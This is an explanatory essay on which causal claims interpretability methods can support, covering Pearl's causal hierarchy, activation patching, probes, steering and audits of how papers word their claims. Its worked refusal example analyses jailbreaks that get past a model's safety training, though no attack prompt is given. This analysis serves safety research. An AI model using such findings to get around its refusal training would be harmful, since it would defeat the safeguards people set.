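# What Interpretability Methods Can Establish About the Causes of a Model's Output

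## Observational, interventional and counterfactual questions about a network

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network, usually to explain why the network produced a particular output. Some of its methods record the numbers a network computes between input and output. Others change those numbers and measure the effect on the output. Either way, the explanation is a claim about causes, and the field of causal inference studies which causal claims a given body of evidence can support. Its central result is that causal questions come in three levels, and that evidence at one level is generally not enough to answer questions at the next.

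Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model answers "Paris". The question "Why did it answer Paris?" can mean three things, one at each level. Telling them apart requires a rough picture of how the model arrives at an answer.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work for readers with no technical background. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, splits "Colosseum" into four. The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and each layer in a stack then revises these vectors in turn. Within a layer, a component called attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron then processes each position on its own. The vector at a given layer and position is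 called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the whole model again to get the next token.

One observational question about the activation at the word "Tower" in layer 20 is how often the model answers "Paris" when this activation shows a certain pattern. A researcher answers it by running many prompts and recording the activation and the output each time, without changing anything in the model. The quantity estimated is P(Y | X), the probability of the output Y given that the pattern X is observed.

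An interventional question, written P(Y | do(X = x)), asks how often the model would answer "Paris", on average over some set of prompts, if someone set the activation to a chosen value. Lincroft and colleagues both read this activation and intervene on it. When they translate it into the model's vocabulary, "France" is the closest word and "Paris" is third. Yet copying the same activation into layer 20 of a run on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

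A counterfactual question is about a specific run that happened. For example, the model answered "Paris" to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Would the answer have been different if the activation at "Tower" had been different? This is written P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), the probability that the output would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the output was y′. The Colosseum experiment shows that the activation can produce "Paris" in another prompt, but it does not answer the counterfactual question, because the original "Paris" may also have had other causes.

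The ordering comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) ties the levels to seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what a symptom tells us about a disease, doing covers whether taking aspirin will stop a headache, and imagining covers whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to a model that refuses harmful requests. One can ask whether an activation correlates with refusal, whether changing it changes the refusal rate, or what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its training. In all three questions, X is an activation. A question about a concept, such as whether the model "had the right city in mind", needs a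 second causal model and a relation called causal abstraction to link that model to the network.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

The formal object behind all three levels is the structural causal model. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, it has four parts:

- exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
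- endogenous variables V, whose values the model works out;
- one function for each endogenous variable, which computes it from its direct causes and its exogenous inputs;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

If there are no causal loops, the values of the exogenous variables U determine every other variable, so all the randomness comes from U. For a language model, U would be the prompt and the random numbers used in sampling.

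The do-operator, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally produces X in such a model with the constant x, and leaves every other function and the distribution over U unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate how this differs from observing X with a two-dice example in which X is informative about Y but has no effect on it. X is the sum of the two numbers and Y is their difference. If you see that the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If instead someone reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is unaffected, and P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

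In a longer example of theirs, the answer is different at each level. A quarter of the patients in an imaginary population are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps these patients and harms the rest. Doctors mostly give it to people with a symptom that only resistant patients develop.

- Observation: 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of the untreated, so the drug looks excellent.
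- Intervention: if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. On average it kills people.
- Counterfactual: of the patients who went untreated and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

These facts are consistent because the doctors were good at picking the patients who would benefit. Their choices make the drug look good in the records, and also mean that hardly anyone died from not getting the drug.

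### Computing a counterfactual

The 2% figure comes out of a three-step procedure that Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer what you can about the exogenous variables from what you observed.
2. Change the variable in question, as the do-operator prescribes.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred exogenous values held in place.

A plain intervention lacks the first step. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the web forum LessWrong, explains this step through a game of chance. To say what would have happened had you played differently, you have to know whether the replay gets "the same" die roll.

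Suppose X and U are independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and we can see X and an outcome Y but not U. In model A, Y = U, so X has no effect on Y. In model B, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. The table lists what Y would be for each value of U.

| Hidden coin U | A: Y if X = 0 | A: Y if X = 1 | B: Y if X = 0 | B: Y if X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
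| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither observation nor experiment can distinguish model A from model B. In both models, Y is 1 half the time whatever the observed value of X, so P(Y = 1 | X) = 0.5. Each column of the table holds one 0 and one 1, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) are also 0.5 in both models. A randomised trial of any size would therefore show no effect of X on Y.

Suppose now that on one occasion X was 0 and Y was 1. Would Y have been 1 had X been 1?

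In model A, abduction gives U = 1, because Y copies U. Setting X to 1 does not change U, so the recomputed Y is still 1 and the answer is yes.

In model B, abduction also gives U = 1, because 0 xor U equals 1 only if U is 1. Setting X to 1 and recomputing the outcome gives 1 xor 1, which is 0, so the answer is no.

So the two models give opposite answers about the single case, even though they agree on everything anyone could observe and on the result of every experiment on X. An experiment reveals the columns of the table one at a time, but the counterfactual depends on which values appear together in a row. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) describes this in statistical terms. Randomisation identifies the distribution of each potential outcome separately (the marginals), but many counterfactual quantities depend on their joint distribution, which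 no trial reveals.

Pearl gives an everyday version of Model B. A player wins a dollar for guessing a fair coin correctly and loses a dollar otherwise. Neither guess affects the expected winnings, yet a player who has just won can say with certainty, "Had I acted differently I would have lost." Bareinboim and colleagues present nearly the same pair of models as a medical trial that finds no effect. If a patient took the treatment and died, under one model the patient would have died anyway, and under the other the patient would have lived if left untreated.

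### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard prove that such cases are the norm. They say that one level *collapses* to a lower one, for a given system, if every structural causal model that matches the system on all questions at the lower level also matches it on all questions at the higher level. If the counterfactual level collapsed to the interventional one, experiments alone could answer every counterfactual question about the system. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of models in which any such collapse occurs has measure zero.

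"In general" here means "except on a set of measure zero". If a structural causal model were drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability of getting one with a collapse would be exactly zero. A collapse is still possible, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 can be exactly one half, even though the probability of that is zero. The paper mentions an exception for systems whose functional relations are deterministic.

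The gap between observation and intervention is wider than the gap between intervention and counterfactual, and it has no exceptions. For any system whose variables depend on one another, one can write a rival model in which no observed variable affects any other and a single hidden common cause produces all the correlations. This model produces the same observational data, but interventions have different effects in it. The gap between intervention and counterfactual needs a more delicate proof, because most changes to a model's functions would alter the result of some experiment. Roughly, one finds two settings of the exogenous variables that give different values for some potential outcome and swaps those values with a small probability. This changes some joint probability but no experimental result.

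Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a companion result that also covers systems with infinitely many variables. They show that the exceptional models form a "meager" set, a topologist's term for a negligible one. It follows that no statistical test could verify that a system belongs to this set. The theorem limits what follows from data alone, so any assumption that lets someone infer counterfactuals from experiments has to rest on something else, such as knowledge of how the system works.

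### Why experiments stop short of counterfactuals

Pearl's own explanation of the second gap is less mathematical. In a controlled experiment, some people get a drug and others don't, but we can't find out how a person who got the drug would have fared without it. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) repeats the argument in nearly the same words: "we cannot re-run an experiment on human subjects who were treated".

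How much this argument proves depends on what the experimenter can physically do. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) frames this as "realizability", meaning whether the available operations can produce samples from the counterfactual distribution, including how a single unit's outcomes depend on each other. For the dead patient, they cannot. But anyone who holds a network's weights can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, and much of the disagreement about interpretability is over how much such reruns can establish.

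Pearl also concludes that computing counterfactuals requires a functional or structural equation model, or at least knowledge of some of its properties. *Sufficient Causes* lists two ingredients, the functions that relate the variables and the distribution of the unobserved factors. A causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes with probabilities in place of functions, predicts the effect of every possible action but is not enough to compute counterfactuals. In the two-coin example, both models give the same probabilities, with Y equal to 1 half the time whatever X is. Only the functions distinguish copying U from comparing it with X.

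### Estimands and identifiability

In causal inference, an *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question asked. For a probe of refusal, it might be how well an activation predicts refusal, and for an experiment, how much altering the activation changes the refusal rate. Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often leave the estimand unstated, so that the same word, "mechanism" or "feature", stands for different quantities in different papers. Pearl uses the term a little more narrowly, for the formula that turns available data into the answer. If gender is the only thing that affects both who takes a drug and who recovers, the effect of the drug is Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), which is the average of the recovery rates within each gender, weighted by each gender's share of the population.

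An estimand is *identifiable* if the available evidence and assumptions fix its value. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) states this as a requirement that all models satisfying the assumptions give the same answer. In the coin example, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is identifiable from a randomised experiment because any model that fits the results gives 0.5. Whether Y would have been 1 in the single case is not identifiable, because models A and B both fit the results but give different answers.

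Adding an assumption can change that. Suppose we know that raising X from 0 to 1 never lowers Y. Wu and Wang list this assumption, called monotonicity, among the standard ways of determining a joint distribution. Under it, raising X cannot change Y from 1 to 0 for any value of the hidden coin. Since the average of Y is the same under X = 0 and X = 1, raising X cannot change Y from 0 to 1 either, so the answer must be the one model A gives. The experiment alone did not settle the question, so this answer is only as reliable as the assumption about the mechanism.

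Evidence often rules out some hypotheses but leaves several. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for the remaining hypotheses that no available interaction with the model can tell apart, and they call a quantity identifiable "up to" that class. Their example at the lowest level is an activation that accurately predicts refusal. The effect of changing the activation is not identifiable from this fact, because an earlier layer may carry another concept that drives both the activation and the refusal.

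### The methods

Most interpretability experiments on language models use one or more of five techniques.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether the landmark in the prompt is in France. It does not change the activations, so its accuracy measures how well the property can be decoded from them.

*Activation patching* replaces chosen activations in a run on one prompt with those saved from a run on another, and measures how the output probabilities change. The choice of prompts determines which parts of the model the experiment identifies. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" identifies the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies those that deal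 with the language.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to shift its behaviour, for example towards refusing requests. Joshi and colleagues mention cases in which a probe reads a property accurately along some direction, but steering along the same direction fails to change behaviour reliably.

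A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that a person can name each feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, so it produces a workable description of the activations, but not necessarily the only one.

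## The view that each level of evidence limits what may be claimed

On one view, the three levels of evidence limit claims in interpretability just as they do in medicine. Methods that only read activations can support claims about correlation, and methods that change activations can support claims about average effects, but neither can establish what would have happened in a particular run.

Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, proposed an early version of this view. They thought researchers were defining interpretability by its tools, and wanted to define it by its questions instead. They sorted these questions into three kinds. An example of a statistical question is "Which features matter most for this classification?" An interventional one is "How does the output change if we force a feature to a value that never occurs in the data?" A counterfactual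 one is "How would the output have changed if some feature had not occurred?" They followed Pearl in holding that only functional or structural equation models can answer counterfactual questions. Their framework was hypothetical, with no experiments, and mostly concerned input features. A researcher would pick out the features that correlate with an outcome, use a causal graph to find which of them are causes, and fit a structural equation model to those. This would identify causes in the data, such as what brings on a disease, and not causes inside the trained model.

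In a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Joshi and colleagues apply the three levels to the inside of the network. Researchers who write that a component "mediates" a behaviour, or that a feature "controls" a capability, are making causal claims even if they don't think of their work as causal inference. Causal inference has rules about what supports such claims, and findings that break those rules tend to fail later. Joshi and colleagues cite circuits that account for a behaviour on the test prompts but are unreliable on others, edits to a model's factual knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text.

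Collecting more evidence of the same kind does not support a stronger kind of claim. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised. No amount of looking and weighing will tell them apart, but a magnet will. Similarly, a probe could be equally accurate on two networks when only one uses the information the probe reads, and running the probe on another million prompts would not show which one does.

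Joshi and colleagues argue that even researchers who are content with any method that works in practice will want to know when it will stop working. Suppose a dataset's cheerful texts are all about holidays and its gloomy ones are all about taxes. A method that learns "sentiment" from these texts may have learned the topic instead, or a blend of the two. A researcher who has asked what the data can identify knows in advance to test the method on a gloomy text about a holiday.

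### The refusal example

Joshi and colleagues work through their example of refusal at all three levels. Here, y is 1 when the model refuses a harmful request and 0 when it complies, and h is the activation at a chosen layer.

At the observational level, a researcher tests whether a layer's activations h predict refusal y, that is, whether P(y | h) ≠ P(y). The researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether the activations differ between those prompts and the rest. A positive result supports the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes refusal, because later layers may ignore this information.

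At the interventional level, the researcher replaces the activation with a fixed value h*, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares the resulting refusal rate, P(y | do(h = h*)), with the ordinary rate, P(y). If the two rates differ, intervening on this activation changes refusal under the conditions tested. This result does not show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training.

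In one successful jailbreak, the prompt was x₀, the activation was h₀ and the model complied. The counterfactual question is whether some value h* gives y<sub>h←h*</sub>(x₀) = 1, meaning that the model would have refused the same prompt if the activation had been h*. Finding such a value supports the claim that the change would have caused refusal in this run. According to Joshi and colleagues, extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model.

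Some of the overclaims on this list are not mistakes about levels. "The same intervention will work on new jailbreaks" is an interventional claim, like the result it overextends, but it concerns different prompts. Researchers in causal inference treat this problem separately, as *transportability*, the question of when an effect found in one population holds in another. The counterfactual result concerns a single prompt, so it is less general than the interventional one. Moving up a level does not make a finding generalise, although the paper's title promises generalisation.

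The version of the abstract on the ICML poster page confuses the two problems by describing counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples". In Pearl's sense, a counterfactual is about an example already seen. Current studies may well be unable to verify predictions about unseen examples, but that would be true even without the third level.

### Which methods reach which level

The table lists the levels that Joshi and colleagues assign to the common methods. "Automatic descriptions" are short texts, usually written by a language model, describing what a sparse autoencoder's feature responds to.

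| Method | Level of evidence | What the evidence supports | A claim that goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Observational | A classifier can read the concept from the activations | The model uses the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | Observational | A few features at a time are enough to reconstruct the activations | These are the model's own concepts, and the only such set |
| Automatic descriptions | Observational | The description predicts which new texts activate the feature | The feature stands for the concept named |
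| Patching and ablation | Interventional | Changing these components changes behaviour on the tested prompts | These components are the mechanism |
| Steering | Interventional | Adding the vector shifts behaviour | The vector is the variable the model itself uses |

Very few methods reach the counterfactual level. The ones they list are patching aimed at one specific run, tests of whether a component is necessary, proofs that a mechanism is unique, and causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever a proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

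Joshi and colleagues do not draw the line between the second and third levels consistently. They list causal scrubbing as a counterfactual method but elsewhere cite it as one that yields interventional evidence. Their main classification treats interchange interventions, which give an internal variable the value it takes on a second input, as interventional, and they argue in an appendix that these interventions do not amount to counterfactuals. Yet the checklist for authors at the end of the paper has "interchange interventions → counterfactual". Other researchers will therefore struggle to apply the scheme consistently.

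Joshi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a claim can go beyond its evidence. One is a mismatch between the level of the claim and the level of the evidence, as when someone concludes from a probe's accuracy that the model uses the concept. Researchers can address this with a different kind of experiment, in which they change the activation along the direction the probe found and test whether the model's behaviour changes.

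The other fault is to claim one answer when the evidence fits several, which can happen even when the claim is at the right level. Suppose that ablating a group of attention heads (the units that work in parallel within an attention component) stops a model from refusing. This shows that those heads matter to refusal on the prompts tested, but it doesn't show that they are *the* refusal circuit, since ablating some other group might have the same effect. Repeating the ablation on more prompts would not settle this. The researcher has to rule out the other groups or make an assumption that excludes them. The same problem arises with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

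### Whether patching yields counterfactuals

Activation patching seems to let researchers answer counterfactual questions directly. For example, to see what the model would have answered to the Eiffel Tower prompt if its activation at layer 5 had been the one it computes for the Colosseum prompt, a researcher can copy that activation into the Eiffel Tower run and read the output.

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the action step of Pearl's procedure of abduction, action and prediction. The other two steps infer the exogenous factors behind the original run and hold them fixed. This requires a structural causal model, which Joshi and colleagues think patching lacks. They conclude that most counterfactual claims in the field are interventional results described in counterfactual language.

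It is unclear which exogenous factors Joshi and colleagues have in mind. They ask what it was about the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, that led from this prompt to "Paris". But if the program always picks the most probable token, the only exogenous variable is the prompt, which the researcher typed. The obvious reply is that the network itself is the missing structural model. Joshi and colleagues leave some room for this reply, because their open research questions include when activation patching coincides with counterfactual conditioning in transformers.

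Their criticism is stronger when applied to how researchers report patching. Most studies give an average over many prompts. If a patch lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 60%, the average does not show which prompts it affected, or whether it also turned some compliant answers into refusals. A researcher who claimed from that average alone that "these heads caused the model to refuse this request" would indeed only be restating an interventional result, even though they could have looked up the individual run.

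### The pilot study of wording

To see how often claims go beyond what the method can establish, Joshi and colleagues extracted 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published from 2021 to 2026. They chose the papers to cover the main types of method, not at random. Under human oversight, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 gave each claim two scores from 1 to 3, one for the level that the method can reach and one for the level that the wording implies. A probing result described as "decodable from layer 6" scores 1 and 1, which is no gap. If the wording is instead that the model "encodes" the property, the result scores 1 and 3, a gap of two levels.

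People's role was limited to defining the levels, reviewing the worked examples that guided the model, and setting up a check of 43 claims from 12 papers against the original text. In that check, 84% of the claims needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

Of the 185 scored claims, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with a 95% interval of about 44 to 63%. The gap was one level in 76 cases and two levels in 23. Lack of space does not seem to be the reason, because the rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, at 35%. In 12 cases the gap rested only on the word "the" or a conventional verb, and a stricter coding that does not count these as gaps lowers the overall rate to 47%.

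Seven language models then independently labelled the same 186 claims. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the claim, below the minimum of 0.6 they had set beforehand. All seven models agreed on the level of only 34% of the claims.

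The headline figure therefore depends a good deal on the labeller. DeepSeek V3 labelled 34% of claims as having a gap, and Mistral Large labelled 66%. Opus 4.5, also one of the seven, labelled 42% when run with a fixed prompt and no human in the loop, well below the 53.5% from its first session. The published interval of 44 to 63% accounts only for the choice of papers, so the real uncertainty is wider. The models may also share biases, according to the paper, since all of them learned from the same literature.

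Joshi and colleagues warn against taking the gap rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. They measured what a reader could take a sentence to mean, not what its writers intended or whether the result is correct. They scored a hedged phrase such as "may encode" the same as "encodes". One paper with a gap used very strong terms to describe how it reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated that result.

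### Are "encodes" and "computes" counterfactual claims?

The result also depends on what the verbs mean. The pilot study's codebook puts "encodes", "represents", "computes", "performs" and "stores" at the counterfactual level, along with phrases like "THE circuit".

In their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues treat "X encodes Y" as a claim about what would have happened in one observed run. This reading is hard to defend, and they do not use it consistently. The checklist at the end of their paper treats the phrase as a claim of association, while their discussion of probes treats it as a claim that the model uses the information, which an intervention could test. A researcher could therefore follow the checklist and use "encodes" to report a probe result, and the pilot study would still record a two-level gap. The readings in the checklist and the probe discussion are more natural, since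 an activation can encode a property by carrying information about it, or in the stronger sense that later computation relies on it.

The case for "computes" is better. Saying that an attention head computes whether a name has appeared before describes a function from the head's inputs to its output. In the two-coin example, models A and B gave the same results in every experiment on X and differed only in their functions. A claim about a function can therefore go beyond any set of average effects, and someone who knows all the functions can also work out the counterfactuals. That is a reason to place "computes" above the interventional level, although it too is a general claim rather than a claim about a single case.

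"THE circuit" does not belong there by the paper's own account. Another appendix describes the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" as a failure to rule out alternatives, not a mismatch of levels.

Most of the headline result depends on these choices. Of the 186 claims, 36 rested on observational methods and 150 on interventions. One could merge the interventional and counterfactual levels, on the grounds that anyone who can rerun the network can answer both kinds of question. Only the 36 observational claims could then show a gap, and the 23 claims with a two-level gap certainly would, so the rate would fall from 53.5% to between 12% and 19%. The pilot study is therefore fairly weak evidence that researchers present correlations as causes. It mostly found mechanistic language about the results of interventions, and the two sides disagree about whether such language is an overclaim.

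### Validation is not identification

Evidence can fit several answers wherever one draws the line between levels. This problem is the main concern of Lin and Liu (2026), who sum up their position as "Validation is not identification" in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*.

In this view, validation means measuring what changed after an intervention, and identification is the reason that change points to one mechanism rather than another. Suppose that patching one attention head restores the correct answer in 80% of runs. The 80% is a validation result. To conclude that the head is part of the model's normal route to the answer, one has to assume, among other things, that the patch did not activate a parallel route that is usually inactive, and a higher percentage would not make that assumption safer.

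Lin and Liu audited published papers to see whether researchers state such assumptions. They used four codes:

- whether the abstract makes a causal claim, and on what basis;
- whether the main text states the identification assumptions;
- whether the paper includes a test that could prove an assumption false;
- whether the paper offers a validation metric as causal support in place of stated assumptions, which they call substitution.

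One coder applied these to ten papers that Lin and Liu had picked to cover several methods. Two coders then applied them to 30 papers. Kappa in the table is another measure of agreement, where 0 means no better than chance. The ranges in the third column reflect different coders or different rules for settling disagreements.

| Code | 10 papers | 30 papers | Kappa for the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | 2 explicit but without a stated basis, 8 implicit | 18–22 implicit | 0.56 |
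| Assumptions stated | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 0 in a dedicated section | 0.26 |
| Test of an assumption | 0 full, 3 partial, 7 none | – | 0.52 |
| Substitution | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 19–26 yes | 0.43 |

The larger audit adds less evidence than its size suggests. Its coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They found that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, but they could hardly have found one in an abstract. Agreement was also low on assumptions and on substitution, the two codes that matter most to the argument. When another person recoded the 30 papers for assumptions, agreement with the settled labels was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08. Lin and Liu suggest that the low agreement on assumptions strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to code. But coders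 who cannot see the main text would disagree about its contents however clearly it was written.

In the audit of ten papers, the coder did search the main texts, but Lin and Liu's descriptions do not match the papers in at least three cases.

The clearest case is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which set out to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit it describes has 26 attention heads, and parallel pathways are among its main findings. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that normally copy the name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Lin and Liu, however, say that the study patched ten heads, tested no assumption and "never engaged with" the possibility of parallel pathways.

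They also tested whether their circuit was complete. If it is, the circuit and the whole model should perform similarly after the same heads are removed from both. This held when they removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a difference of up to 87% of the model's original score. They report in the introduction that the circuit fails the hardest tests. It is odd to code the paper as having no test that could prove an assumption false, because this test disproved the assumption that the circuit was complete.

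The study also illustrates Lin and Liu's slogan better than anything in the audit. The score measures the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, and it averages 3.56 for the whole model. The 26-head circuit scored 0.46 lower. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the whole model's score. The simpler circuit is the better explanation by this measure of validation, but it failed completeness tests that the 26-head circuit passed.

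Another audited paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), shows that patching an activation along a single direction can change the output through a route that the model was not using. The direction combines two parts. One part differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but is normally the same for both prompts. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first part to change the second, which then changes the output. Lin and Liu instead report that two directions at right angles to each other produced the same change in behaviour. They also write that Makelov, Lange and Nanda assumed the patched subspace to be the sole driver of the effect, but the paper's main point is that this kind of inference can fail.

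The third is *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an influential paper on sparse autoencoders by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. Lin and Liu describe it as a study of GPT-2, but Bricken and colleagues studied a much smaller transformer with a single layer. They took "an agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description, although they thought their results hinted at the former. They also reported that features split into finer ones in larger dictionaries, which suggests that they did not assume, as Lin and Liu say they did, that features cannot be broken down further.

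This casts doubt on the codes that required judgement, such as whether a paper tested its assumptions, but it does not affect the finding that no audited paper has a section dedicated to identification assumptions.

### The proposed disclosure rule

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or a claim of association.
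2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what would remain of their conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

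The rule is modeled on econometrics, where authors are expected to say at the outset why their data support a causal conclusion. This did not end disputes in that field, but it gave critics a specific argument to challenge. Lin and Liu acknowledge the obvious risk that authors will write boilerplate. They want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, but that is hard to enforce. Authors could also avoid the rule by dropping causal language, which Lin and Liu accept.

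They apply the rule to the GPT-2 study. Wang and colleagues would have had to state that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching does not activate parallel routes, and that the score captures the behaviour of interest. They had already published evidence against the first, and the backup heads they found show that the second cannot be taken for granted. Following the rule would have required few new experiments, but Wang and colleagues would have had to report the circuit's known failures next to the claim they qualify.

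## The view that a network is its own structural model

Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching cannot answer counterfactual questions because it lacks a structural causal model. The opposing view is that the network itself is the structural causal model. On this view, the causal hierarchy limits people who know a system only through data, such as doctors who have survival records but no equations for the human body. It doesn't limit someone who has a network's weights, because they already have its equations.

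Each part of a structural causal model corresponds to a part of the network. The prompt is the exogenous variable. The activations and the output are the endogenous variables, and the weights determine the function that computes each of them. The distribution over the exogenous variable is the mix of prompts the researcher chooses to study. Overwriting an activation and letting the rest of the network run replaces that activation's function with a constant, as the do-operator does. If the program samples its output, the random numbers are also exogenous, but the probabilities it samples from depend only on the prompt.

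Several researchers treat a network as its own structural model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a network as a deterministic causal model and leave out probability. They write that "we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model", and contrast networks with brains, economies and the weather, where nobody can measure or set the individual variables exactly. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as the chain H<sub>1</sub> = f<sub>1</sub>(X), H<sub>2</sub> = f<sub>2</sub>(H<sub>1</sub>), Y = f<sub>3</sub>(H<sub>2</sub>), with the input X as the only exogenous variable. The input and the intervention together determine all the activations and the output. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, describes multilayer perceptrons the same way.

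If a network is its own structural model, abduction, usually the hard step in computing a counterfactual, becomes trivial. A doctor has to infer hidden facts about a patient who died to say whether that patient would have lived without the treatment, and cannot rerun the case to check. To find out what a network would have answered, a researcher can look up the prompt and run it again.

### A network with two activations

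A very small network is enough to check these claims by hand. It has one input x, two activations and one output:

- h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x)
- h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, x − 1)
- y = 2h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>

The table shows two ordinary runs, followed by two runs at x = 3 in which one activation comes from the run at x = 1.

| Run | h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
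| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x = 3, with h<sub>1</sub> from x = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x = 3, with h<sub>2</sub> from x = 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose the network has produced 4 at x = 3, and we ask what it would have produced had h<sub>1</sub> been 1. Abduction gives x = 3. The action step sets h<sub>1</sub> to 1. In the prediction step, h<sub>2</sub> stays at 2 because it depends only on x, so y is 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. If the question is about h<sub>2</sub> instead, the answer is 6. The equations give a definite answer in both cases, although no ordinary input produces either of the patched pairs of activations, which is a separate worry about patching.

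Suppose a researcher sets h<sub>2</sub> to zero on both inputs and reports the average effect. At x = 3, the output rises from 4 to 6, an effect of +2. At x = 1, h<sub>2</sub> is already zero, so the output does not change. The average effect is +1, which is wrong for both inputs.

Reporting the full distribution of outputs would not fix this. The outputs are 2 and 4 without the intervention, and 2 and 6 with it. If the researcher has lost track of which output came from which input, one input could also have gone from 2 to 6 and the other from 4 to 2, which would be effects of +4 and −2. The two-coin example had the same problem, because experiments revealed the columns of the table but not the rows. Here the researcher can recover the rows by keeping a log of the inputs.

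### Which levels collapse

Ibeling and Icard proved that experiments almost never settle counterfactual questions. But they also show that in any fully deterministic model, the interventional facts determine all the counterfactual ones.

"Fully deterministic" means that the exogenous variables have a single fixed value, so every experiment has one possible outcome, with probability 1. If the outcome of each of two interventions is certain, only one joint distribution is possible, the one in which both outcomes occur. The table in the two-coin example had two rows because the hidden coin could land either way. The table for a network running on one fixed prompt has a single row, and the columns determine it.

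So for a fixed prompt, the counterfactual level collapses to the interventional level. This does not hold for a population of prompts when a researcher has only the distribution of results from each experiment, as the outputs of 2 and 6 showed. But a researcher who records the results for each prompt can apply the argument to each one and then count the results.

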